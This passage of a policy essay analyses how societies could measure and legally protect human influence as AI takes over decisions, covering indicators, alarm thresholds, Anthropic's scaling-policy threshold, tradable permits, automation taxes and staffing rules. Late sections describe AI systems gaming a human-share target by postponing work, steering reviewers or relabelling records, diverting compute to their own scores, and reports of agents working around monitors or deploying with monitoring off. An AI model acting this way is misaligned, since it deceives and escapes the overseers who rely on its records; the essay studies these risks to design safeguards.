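A stronger reply is that if people can build AI systems that reliably serve their owners, at no competitive disadvantage, AI managers would have no interests of their own. The commenter who made this point compared it to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers fully devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their position. This reply answers the argument about managers and much of the argument about leaks, but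 only if the AI systems serve the shareholders rather than the chief executive or the company's growth for its own sake.

Other writers expect capital to matter more, because people without it will have no way to catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a scenario in which AI does all the work, including starting companies, and gives everyone equally good investment advice, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and each person's share of the total stays roughly fixed.

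The forecasts differ mainly on whether AI agents hold capital of their own. If they do, human owners' share can shrink as the aristocrats' did; otherwise, every dollar that leaks from one human owner goes to another. Limits on AI ownership therefore protect the human share of capital most if Millidge's account of leakage is right. They do much less to keep humans in management, because an AI system can run a company it has no stake in.

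Some people doubt that the human share is worth defending. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the aristocracy comparison to describe a peaceful future in which humans and AIs share power and both benefit. A commenter on Millidge's essay argued similarly that many individual aristocrats gained from industrialization and came to care about people outside their class. Another commenter called this surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and asked whether the new rulers would care about humans in return. Someone who accepts the case for sharing power would still need to check that it is really being shared, and an indicator of who controls what would let them do so.

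### When very few humans hold the control

Even if humans keep control of capital, a small share of them may hold most of it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock. A country would have a coefficient of 0.9 if a tenth of its people owned all the stock in equal amounts and the rest owned none. Ownership of technology startups is even more concentrated.

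This concentration tends to reinforce itself. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, recounts the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich save more of their income and also earn higher returns, because large fortunes can pay for better managers and reach more kinds of investment. If one fortune earns 7 percent a year and another earns 5 percent, the ratio of the first to the second doubles in about 37 years. Equally good AI advice for everyone might remove the difference in returns, but not the difference in saving.

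It is unclear how much most people gain from human control of this kind. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, inequality among a country's residents is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the profits. A person without shares could similarly argue that it makes little difference to them whether the profits go to an AI system or to a billionaire in the next town.

A billionaire is still preferable in some ways to an AI system that might need none of what humans need. Human owners need breathable air and a food supply, so they have some interest in keeping the world habitable for everyone. They also die, quarrel and divide their estates, which gives other people occasional chances to regain influence. But these advantages protect people's survival better than their influence, and could be weakened by AI. An owner with an automated workforce and police force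 depends on hardly anyone. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society under a locked-in ruling caste, in which those with power have less reason to care about other people.

A floor on the human share of control therefore guards against one bad outcome and ignores another. A second number can cover the gap. If each controller i holds a share sᵢ of all human-controlled capital, the effective number of controllers is

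N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

When ten people control a tenth each, N is 10. When one of the ten controls 91 percent and the others 1 percent each, N is about 1.2. Humans control everything in both cases, so only N shows the difference.

Spreading the income from capital does not necessarily raise N. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are those that spread the returns from capital widely, such as universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake. For example, if 1,000 owners control equal amounts of capital in a country of 100,000 people, N is 1,000. If a public fund then buys 60 percent of each owner's holdings on behalf of all citizens and shares out the returns equally, income from capital becomes much more equal, but the fund's board casts 60 percent of the votes and N falls to 2.8. If citizens could vote their own stakes, N would rise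 to about 6,000, unless most of them let the same AI adviser vote for them.

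## Setting the floors and combining the indicators

A regulator could set the floor for an indicator based on its past levels, what people accept as legitimate, or an estimate of the point at which people could no longer regain lost influence.

### Choosing the level

A past level is the easiest floor to defend, because people have already lived with it, but the choice of year matters a great deal. Suppose humans made 90 percent of the decisions in an industry in 2015 and 70 percent in 2026. A floor at the 2015 level puts the industry in breach from the first day, while a floor at the 2026 level leaves every loss so far in place. A floor that is reset each year from the latest data is worse. If the law only forbids the human share to fall by more than 5 percent from one year to the next, the industry can comply for ten years while that share falls by about 40 percent.

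A floor based on legitimacy depends on the kind of decision. Many people would reject a murder verdict from a jury with one AI member, but few would care if software issued every parking ticket. The floor could be 100 percent for verdicts and close to zero for tickets. Surveys or citizens' assemblies could show what people accept. However, people tend to accept what they are used to, so a floor that follows public opinion may fall along with the indicator.

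The remaining option is to find the point of no return and set the floor some distance above it. This addresses the worry about disempowerment most directly and allows harmless automation, but nobody knows where that point is.

### What is known about the point of no return

Moon and Boudreaux cite several theories in which people can lose so much decision-making that they no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reclaim it. Their own model defines only an end state, in which a single coalition decides everything. Recovery could become impossible long before that. A country might still have thousands of coalitions with human members but nobody who can run the payment system without AI, so the distance to the end state probably overstates how much more influence people can lose and still recover it.

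Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed unit and that no particular size of gap serves as a universal safety threshold. The trend is also hard to interpret, because a growing gap may still leave an adequate margin and a constant one may already be unsafe.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models one way a point of no return could arise. The model assumes that good decisions combine general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of one's own situation. People add to the shared knowledge when they learn for themselves, and they learn less when AI agents advise them well. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, shared knowledge has a critical threshold because it needs constant effort to maintain.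 In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefits.

Such a threshold can be abrupt. For example, a country might keep 40 air traffic controllers who could take over from software. A tenth of them retire each year, and a school that needs 40 controllers as teachers trains their replacements. The number holds steady at 40, but if it falls to 39 the school closes, and seven years later fewer than half are left. An official watching the count would have little reason to worry about losing one controller.

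These models make it plausible that points of no return exist, but they don't show where one lies in any real society. That point would differ between fields and could move as AI improves. A figure such as 40 percent is therefore a working assumption, and a regulator should put a wide range around it.

### Sounding the alarm before the floor

If influence becomes unrecoverable at 40 percent, the indicator falls three points a year and a response takes two years to work, action must start at 46 percent. A regulator who waits for 40 percent will watch the indicator fall to 34 before the response has any effect. In general, the alarm level is

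A = C + vT

where C is the point of no return, v is how many points the indicator loses each year, and T is the number of years a response needs. If lawmakers want a cushion and set the legal floor at 43 percent, the floor replaces C in the formula and the alarm moves up to 49.

Small changes in the assumptions raise the alarm level considerably.

| Assumption | Action must start at |
|---|---|
| As above | 46% |
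| The published figure is half a year old | 47.5% |
| The decline speeds up to six points in the second year | 49% |
| The point of no return is at 45% | 51% |
| All three changes together | 55.5% |

A high alarm level makes false alarms more likely, because the figures also move by chance. If a reading can be two points too low, an alarm at 46 percent may sound when the true value is 48. The regulator could wait for a second bad reading a year later, but the true value could fall another three points in that time, so the alarm would have to move to 49. Graduated alarms are a better solution. An early one could trigger minor requirements, such as more frequent reporting, and a later one could stop further automation.

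### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research

Anthropic already has an alarm of this kind, though it concerns the speed of AI progress rather than the level of human influence. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research and development. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

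The company can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate, making two years' progress in one. The second way also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power together normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, so at double the rate they would multiply it by 81.

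To reach the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the higher of two rates: the rate the company would expect without significant AI help, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If a capability index would normally rise by 10 points a year but once rose by 15 a year for three generations, the threshold is 30 points a year. This strict baseline prevents some false alarms but also delays true ones.

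Anthropic has also had to clarify the wording. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year, which some readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1. Researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

It has been hard this year to tell whether such a threshold has been crossed. In August, Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both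 organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR separately estimated the acceleration since October 2025 at a factor of about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range extends from well below the threshold to well above it.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company also acknowledged that it had noticed a previous significant acceleration only afterward. If it did cross the threshold by mid-July, the determination came almost four months late, which at double speed is nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

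Letting a company act on forecasts is a sensible answer to late data, and a floor on human influence could do the same. But outsiders need to see the forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing those for future models. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A regulator could similarly require precautions whenever a company cannot show that it is above a floor. The current policy also suggests adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding consequences, so that requirements would tighten in stages.

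The prescribed response is much weaker than the definition. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version instead describes plans for this threshold, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats. It also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company can still choose to pause, and on November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A law that sets a floor would have to state the response in advance, because otherwise the two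 years in the formula could pass before anyone agreed on one.

### One index or separate floors

Combining several indicators into a composite index would give a government only one number to watch and one floor to enforce, but the index can hide a large loss in a single indicator. The two societies below have the same average, but in the second, labor has lost most of its influence.

| Score, from 0 to 1 | Society A | Society B |
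|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Labor's share of income | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Human control of capital | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both societies would pass a floor of 0.55 on the average, but Society B would fail if each score had its own floor of 0.4. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is a compromise that falls further than the average when one score is very low. The United Nations adopted it in 2010 for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. With a floor of 0.55 on the geometric mean, Society B would fail, but a society with scores of 1, 0.2 and 1 would still pass, at 0.58.

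The result also depends on the weights. If human decisions count for half and the other two scores for a quarter each, Society B scores higher than Society A, 0.69 to 0.60. If labor counts for three-fifths and the others for a fifth each, Society A scores higher, 0.56 to 0.44. Equal weights are no more neutral than these, since they treat a point of labor income as worth as much as a point of control over capital.

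Scaling also affects how much an indicator counts, though less visibly than the published weights do. The labor share, for example, has to be converted to a score between 0 and 1 before it can enter the index. If 0 stands for a labor share of zero and 1 for a share of 100 percent, a fall of three percentage points lowers the score by 0.03. If the scale runs from 40 to 60 percent instead, the same fall lowers the score by 0.15, so labor counts five times as much even though the published weights are the same.

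Statisticians can judge which figures are reliable, but they have no special knowledge of how much leverage at work is worth compared with control of capital. A legislature or a citizens' assembly should make that political choice. It would be best to settle the weights and scales before anyone calculates the scores and then fix them for several years, because a government that can change them later can usually find a combination under which it passes.

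A composite can reflect that influence in one area may partly make up for a loss in another, which separate floors ignore. People with effective votes and widely spread capital, for example, might need less leverage as workers. Separate floors can also miss a broad decline, since a society that scores 0.41 on everything passes every floor of 0.4. Each added floor raises the chance of a false alarm. If each indicator has a 5 percent chance of a false breach in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one is 14 percent with three indicators and 64 percent with 20. A reasonable arrangement is a few separate binding floors, with a composite used only to warn of broad decline.

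### Participation thresholds by domain

Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes domains, including democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Each minimum should reflect what legitimacy and reversibility require in that domain. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the makeup of decisive coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

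Legitimacy and reversibility can call for different thresholds even on one board. The table shows a board of five that decides by majority.

| AI members | Every winning majority includes a human | Humans outnumber AI in every winning majority | Humans can decide without any AI vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | Yes, if all three agree |
| Three | No | No | No |

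If legitimacy means that most of the votes for each decision must come from humans, the board can have only one AI member. If the aim is only that humans can still reverse course on their own, it can have two. The voting rule also matters, and a threshold that specifies only the share of human seats would not account for it. If the board needs four votes to act, two AI members can stop the humans from deciding anything alone.

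The relative importance of the two aims varies by domain. Few customers care who balances the load on a power grid, as long as engineers can take over when the software fails, so reversibility should set the threshold there. In a parliament, many voters would object to a single AI member even if they could remove it at the next election.

### Decisions reserved for humans

A percentage doesn't specify which decisions humans keep. If humans make 90 percent of the decisions at an AI company, the other 10 percent might include switching off the monitoring of its AI agents. A list of non-delegable decisions specifies which ones a rule reserves for humans. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies disclose such lists, and suggest that a government body draw up a common set of categories. Besides the training runs, releases and changes to oversight mentioned earlier, their examples include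 scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside the company, choosing which version of a model to develop further, retiring or replacing a model, and approving, delaying or pausing work based on its risks.

It is unclear which decisions the companies would reserve for humans no matter how capable their agents became. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones.

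A list of decisions reserved for people is easier to audit than a percentage, because a single listed decision made by AI is a breach and nobody has to count all the others. It also doesn't depend on a total that can grow. But it protects only the decisions someone thought to include. A company could reserve 20 decisions a year, automate 100,000 others and still comply. Without the routine work, the people who made those 20 decisions might also get worse at them.

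AI agents could also bring about an outcome reserved for humans through smaller decisions that are not reserved. If humans must approve any large training run, agents might instead run 100 experiments, each a hundredth the size of such a run. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also want to know how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion. A cap on that total would limit the 100 experiments even if none of them individually required human approval.

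Pistillo and colleagues suggest reserving decisions to shut down AI agents or training runs for humans, but warn that agents can do further damage while they wait for a human to intervene. A rule could avoid most of this conflict by letting software stop a run at any time but allowing only humans to decide whether to restart it.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the managers who make reserved decisions by planting flawed proposals among the real ones. They also want companies to describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Planted proposals are a good test in principle, but reserved decisions are rare. A company that approves 12 large training runs a year cannot hide many false ones among them. If its managers catch three of four planted proposals, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20 percent to over 99 percent. An auditor would have to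 combine results over several years or several companies.

Lists and percentages protect against different losses, so a regulator needs both. The list should come first, because it can work before anyone has agreed on how to count decisions.

### Testing whether people could take over again

Moon and Boudreaux also call on organizations to test whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of influence sped up. To pass, an organization would have to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate. The most direct test is to switch off the organization's AI systems for a week and measure what its staff can do.

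A benefits agency might use AI to decide 10,000 claims a week. If its staff manage 2,000 during the drill, the backlog grows by 8,000 a week. The agency can still protect the people who most need help while it hires if only 1,500 of the weekly claims are urgent and the staff can identify them. Repeating the drill each year would show whether this capacity is shrinking. A fall from 2,000 claims to 1,400 would matter more than an equal fall from 5,000 to 4,400, because the staff could no longer handle all 1,500 urgent claims.

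Drills could also help locate the point of no return. If agencies whose staff still decide 30 percent of claims by hand can restore normal service within a year, and agencies at 10 percent cannot, the point for this kind of work probably lies between those two levels. The comparison would be only suggestive, because agencies that decide more claims by hand may also have more money or simpler claims, but it would be better evidence than any published so far. Regulators could then narrow the range by testing agencies in between.

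Testing one organization at a time can make recovery look too easy. Ten agencies might each plan to call back the same 200 retired caseworkers, and each could pass its own drill. If all ten had to restore human decisions in the same month, most would fail. Regulators therefore need some joint drills, or at least a shared register of the people and equipment that each recovery plan relies on.

Everyone also consents to a drill, so although it can show whether caseworkers remember how to assess a claim, it can't show whether a minister, a supplier or the AI system itself would let them take the work back. Auditors can check part of this by reading documents, such as whether the agency may cancel its AI contract and keep its own data. For the rest, a regulator would have to look at actual attempts to take work back from AI, including those that somebody blocked.

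## Turning a floor for society into duties for firms and AI systems

Suppose a country makes a billion consequential decisions each year, and humans make 60 percent of them. A firm that hands its last 100,000 human decisions to AI lowers the share to 59.99 percent, a change too small to detect. The firm keeps all the savings. If the country later falls below its floor, the firm's managers can truthfully say the country would have done so without them. A floor for a whole society therefore binds nobody until a regulator divides it into duties that a particular firm can violate.

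Firms won't close this gap on their own, even if they understand it. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model competing firms that replace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs. The workers were also customers, so each replacement reduces other firms' sales. For example, replacing one worker might save a firm $10,000 and cost all firms together $15,000 in profit. If 100 firms share that loss equally, the firm itself loses only $150, so it goes ahead. If every firm does the same, each saves $10,000 and loses $15,000.

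In the model, more competition and better AI make the problem worse, and universal basic income, retraining and taxes on capital income do not fix it. Only a tax on automation fixes it, because the tax charges each firm for the harm it does to other firms, which is $14,850 per worker in this example. The model concerns consumer demand rather than human influence, but the incentive is similar, because when a firm automates, nearly all of the influence lost belongs to people outside the firm.

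A regulator can divide the decision share among firms by telling each one how many of its decisions humans must make. The labor share is harder to divide because outsourcing changes it. Suppose a firm pays 60 in wages out of 100 in value added, then moves work worth 20 in wages to a contractor. Its wages fall to 40 and its value added to 80, so its labor share drops from 60 to 50 percent, though the same people may do the same jobs. Human control of a company can't be divided at all, because a company is either under human control or not. The rest of this section therefore mostly concerns the decision share.

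### The price of one more human decision

Economists would treat the division as a cost problem. Firm i makes Nᵢ decisions, of which humans make hᵢ, and Cᵢ(hᵢ) is the extra cost of having humans make them. The cheapest way to meet a floor F is to

minimize Σ Cᵢ(hᵢ) subject to Σ hᵢ ≥ F Σ Nᵢ

where hᵢ lies between 0 and Nᵢ. The solution comes with a multiplier, λ, which is the amount by which the total cost rises if the floor requires one more human decision. It works like a price. A firm that can supply another human decision for less than λ should do so, and a firm that would have to spend more should automate.

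Suppose two firms make 100 decisions each, and a rule requires humans to make half of the combined 200. A human decision costs firm A $10 more than an automated one, and costs firm B $40 more. If each firm must have humans make 50 decisions, A spends an extra $500 and B an extra $2,000, for a total of $2,500.

The regulator could instead give each firm 50 permits, each allowing one automated decision, and let the firms trade. A gains from selling a permit at any price above $10, and B gains from buying one below $40. At $25, B buys all 50 of A's permits for $1,250 and saves the $2,000 it would have spent on human decisions. A spends another $500 on human decisions and gains $750 overall. Humans still make 100 decisions, at a total cost of $1,000, but all of them at A and none at B.

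The multiplier here can be anything from $10 to $40. Requiring a 101st human decision would add $40 to the total cost, because A has no more decisions to offer, while requiring only 99 would save $10. Any price between those two amounts leads both firms to the cheapest solution.

| Rule | Human decisions at A | Human decisions at B | Extra cost of human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 50 | 50 | $2,500 |
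| Tradable permits | 100 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Tradable permits, with at least 20 human decisions at each firm | 80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Tax of $5 on each automated decision | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Tax of $25 on each automated decision | 100 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Tax of $45 on each automated decision | 100 | 100 | $5,000 |

Losing human decisions at B matters little if they cost more there only because B has an expensive office. It matters more if they cost more because B's cases are difficult. If A issues parking permits and B approves cancer treatments, for example, trading leaves people deciding on parking permits and software deciding on cancer treatments. Keeping 20 human decisions at B costs an extra $600, or $30 each, and a legislature could reasonably decide that this is cheap.

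### Tradable permits and the lesson of acid rain

Emissions trading is the main precedent. From 1995, the United States capped sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants and let their owners trade allowances. Emissions fell substantially, at a lower cost than the government and industry had forecast. But the damage from sulfur dioxide depends on where it is emitted. Ron Chan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that trading had saved the plants money but moved emissions toward more densely populated areas, and that the added harm to health outweighed the savings. A ton of carbon dioxide, by contrast, warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. The harm from losing human influence also depends on where it is lost, as with sulfur dioxide, so firms should trade permits only within one kind of decision, such as consumer loans.

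The program also depended on instruments in the chimneys that measured emissions continuously, and no instrument measures whether a person really made a decision. A cap can also fail if governments issue too many permits at the start. In the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, governments gave out more permits than companies needed, and by 2007 the price of a permit was close to zero. The same could happen here if firms overstated how many decisions they had already automated.

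A fixed number of permits also doesn't keep the human share steady. If A loses half its business, humans there make 50 decisions while B still automates 100, and the human share drops from 50 to 33 percent. To prevent this, the regulator would have to issue permits in proportion to human decisions. With a floor of F, each human decision would allow (1 − F)/F automated ones, which is one at a floor of 50 percent and four at a floor of 20 percent.

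That makes the scheme resemble what *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) calls a credit program, which sets a baseline for each company but no limit on the total. The paper itself favors an annual cap on the computing power that companies use to run AI for consumers, but not to train it, in order to reward efficiency. Without a cap, a floor on human influence would let AI make any number of decisions as long as human decisions kept pace. This would allow growth but also reward firms for inventing human decisions that nobody needs.

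Permits could apply to machines instead of decisions. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues called Plan A, in which countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the robots and computing power they produce. Companies would bid for permits to build them, and the state would pay the revenue to all citizens. Growiec and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but is harder to evade because companies pay before they build. Ownership stays as concentrated as before. A regulator could count data centers much more easily than decisions, but a limit on computing power applies equally to a hospital that uses AI to read scans for its doctors and one that uses it to replace them.

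Another reason to keep some human decisions at every firm is that people who never make a decision lose the ability to make it, and no firm can buy practice from another. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates 100 people who delegate tasks to AI and gradually lose skill. Requiring them to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, or one day in a five-day week, raised their eventual capability from 0.159 to 0.305 on the model's scale, an increase of 92 percent. Productivity fell by about 20 percent on the day without AI, or 4 percent over the week.

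The comparison already includes some unplanned practice, since the AI in the simulation fails 5 percent of the time. The size of the gain depends on the assumed rate at which skills fade, so the result supports a practice requirement but doesn't show how much practice to require. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends, but does not require, that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

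### Taxes on automation

A tax on automated decisions can produce the same result as permits if the regulator knows the costs. With a tax of $25 per automated decision, A keeps its people and B pays $2,500. The results differ when costs change. If better AI raises the extra cost of a human decision at A from $10 to $30, the $25 tax no longer deters A from automating, and the human share falls from 50 percent to zero. Under the permit scheme, the share stays at 50 percent and the price of a permit rises to between $30 and $40.

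A tax therefore limits what firms spend, while permits limit how far influence falls. The limit on influence matters more if people may be unable to regain influence once it falls below some level. A regulator could contain firms' costs by selling extra permits at, say, $100 each. But a firm willing to pay that price could automate as much as it liked, so the floor would hold only while human decisions cost less than $100.

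Tax systems in many countries currently favor replacing workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that human labor comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. An employer who pays a clerk $50,000 plus $10,000 in social security contributions would save money by switching to software that costs $55,000, even though the software costs more than the clerk's salary. Cutting the contributions would remove the software's advantage without anyone having to define an automated decision. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and using some of it to subsidize human participation in key sectors.

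A single tax rate for the whole economy could backfire. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert some of their computing power from the work their owners want to tasks of their own. In one numerical example, the economy combines software with consumer devices. More AI in the device industry increases both output and diversion there, but it also makes software scarce and expensive. Total diversion falls because the agents that write software do more useful work when it pays better.

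In this example, a small charge on AI in one of the two industries makes people better off, while the same charge in the other makes them worse off. The effect of one industry on the other seems fragile, because it disappears if customers can easily replace software with devices. Pinter also measures people's welfare, not their influence. Still, anyone proposing a tax on automation would have to show how it would affect industries it does not cover.

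### Staffing rules

A regulator could set a minimum number of reviewers for a given amount of AI output, instead of counting decisions. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can do at most 96 in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose AI makes 9,600 decisions a day would need 100 reviewers. The firm couldn't meet this rule by asking the same people to approve decisions faster. The software company that tripled its code changes but increased its reviewers by only half would have broken this rule.

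California's nurse-staffing law is evidence of what such rules achieve. Since 2004, it has limited the number of patients per nurse, for example to two in intensive care and, from 2005, five on general medical and surgical wards. Hospitals hired more nurses, and Linda Aiken and colleagues found in 2010 that California nurses each cared for fewer patients than nurses in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no such law. The effect on patients is less clear. Andrew Cook and colleagues found in 2012 that staffing had increased but the two measures of patient safety they studied had not improved.

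Results from Queensland, Australia, are more encouraging. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals that had to meet nurse-to-patient ratios from 2016 with 28 that did not. Deaths fell in the hospitals with ratios, and the savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were about twice the cost of the extra nurses. The hospitals were not chosen at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the improvement.

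For AI, the evidence suggests that a staffing ratio would reliably increase the number of reviewers, which payroll records can confirm, but might not improve the reviews. Nurses also do useful work even when nothing goes wrong, while a reviewer whose AI system is nearly always right may spend the day approving its decisions. A workable combination is a minimum number of human decisions in each important field, which firms cannot trade away, and a staffing rule wherever humans only review. Trading and taxes are better suited to routine decisions, where it matters less which firms keep humans involved.

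### Floors inside an AI system's objective

Firms will run much of their compliance through AI, so a regulator may want to apply the floor directly to the AI systems. One way is to reward a system for keeping the human share up. The danger is that the system will raise the measured human share in whatever way is easiest.

A bank's lending system and two loan officers might together decide 1,000 applications a day, with each officer able to decide 200. The human share is then 40 percent. If the system must keep that share at 50 percent, it could ask the bank for a third officer. It could also postpone 200 of its own decisions every day, so that the officers make 400 of the remaining 800. Or it could send the officers the 500 easiest cases, each with a confident recommendation, so that they decide faster. The last two options meet the target, but applicants wait longer or officers think less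 about each case. If the system can edit the bank's records, it could also relabel some of its own decisions as human ones.

Pinter's model gives a way to see how much effort an AI agent would put into such a number. The agent has a fixed amount of computing power and cares about both the firm's profit and a score that does not depend on profit, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. If it spends b units of computing on the score, it chooses b so that

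m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

where m is the fraction of profit that the owners expect to keep, and ψ and b₀ describe how much the agent values the score. Suppose the agent has 100 units, a unit of useful work always earns 2, ψ is 100 and b₀ is 10. If m is 1, the agent spends 40 units on the score. If the owners expect to lose half their profit in some common disaster, m falls to 0.5 and the agent spends 90. The full model includes a restraint that this example leaves out, because diversion lowers wages and so makes the remaining useful work more profitable.

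A human share that counts toward an AI system's reward would be a score of this kind, but one that a regulator had added deliberately. The arithmetic also suggests that the incentive to pursue the score is strongest when ordinary business goes badly, which may be when a society most needs accurate figures.

Including the national figure in each system's objective has another flaw. A system that correctly estimates its own effect on that figure will find that the effect is almost zero, like that of the firm with 100,000 decisions, and will do nothing. If thousands of copies instead each try to correct the whole shortfall, together they will overcorrect.

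A permission rule avoids most of this. The bank could let the system decide loans below $5,000 and have an officer decide the rest. The system only has to follow this rule about its own actions. It gains nothing from a higher human share and doesn't need to track it. Someone outside the system monitors the national figure, and if it approaches the floor, the regulator can lower the limit to $2,000.

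The system still has some incentive to influence people. If the bank rewards it for completed loans, it benefits when officers approve quickly, and it could persuade a customer to take three $4,000 loans instead of one $12,000 loan. A permission rule therefore works best when separate software enforces it, for example by blocking the payout of a large loan without an officer's decision.

Even that may not be enough. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors generally block only individual actions by AI agents, so the agents can and do keep looking for ways around the monitors. They also report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. They suggest more aggressive blocking is possible but would probably slow the work. A rule could suspend an agent after several blocked attempts at the same thing, until a person has looked into it.

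### The rising cost of compliance

Keeping a human in a process slows it by a larger proportion as AI takes over the other steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes a person one day and an AI system a hundredth of a day. Automating the first step cuts the total from 10 days to about 9. If AI already does nine of the steps, the project takes 1.09 days, and automating the last one cuts that to 0.1, so keeping a human in that step makes the project take almost 11 times as long.

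Pistillo and colleagues describe this effect at companies that build advanced AI, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how the slowest part of a process limits its speed. They add that these companies expect an early lead to grow into a lasting one, which makes any delay look even more damaging. In the cost problem, λ rises with every improvement in AI, even if the floor stays the same, so a rule that costs firms little when it passes can become their most expensive regulation a few years later.

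The example overstates how much many firms would lose, because speed does not always matter much. A pharmaceutical company that waits two years for trial results loses little if a person spends a day approving the design. Regulators could put the required human steps where the process has to wait anyway, or let the work continue while a person reviews it, as long as the result can't take effect until the review is finished.

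### Moving automated decisions abroad

Firms can also avoid the floor by moving automated decisions abroad. If B transfers its 100 automated decisions to a subsidiary in a country without a floor, the 100 decisions left at home are all made by humans. The national share of human decisions rises from 50 to 100 percent, although B's customers get the same automated answers as before. This leakage weakens the floor and also makes the country look better on the indicator.

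The remedy is to count each decision where the affected person lives, wherever the software runs, so the bank gains nothing by moving its lending system overseas. This works less well for exports. If a furniture company must have people approve its designs and purchases but its foreign rival doesn't have to, the rival can sell more cheaply both at home and abroad.

The European Union faced the same problem with carbon. Most studies of the early years of its carbon market found little sign that production had moved abroad, although companies then received many of their permits free. Since January 2026, the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports of goods such as steel and cement. Customs officials can estimate the emissions from making a ton of steel if they know how the mill makes it. It would be much harder for them to establish how many human decisions went into an imported chair, and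 they could do little to check the exporter's claims.

### Whether such limits are only stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps because of these costs. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it, and they expect companies to be tempted to delegate to AI even when the letter or spirit of the law forbids it. If only some countries adopt a limit, the most powerful economies could end up in the states whose people are most disempowered. The limit's success would therefore depend on international coordination under growing pressure.

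The argument is strong for industries that compete across borders but weaker for courts, benefits offices and elections. A country with human judges may have slower trials than its neighbor, but litigants cannot take a divorce to the neighbor's courts to save money. Human decisions in these institutions could remain affordable for as long as taxpayers wanted them. Armed forces are an exception among public institutions, because a country that requires human approval for every strike may lose to one that does not.

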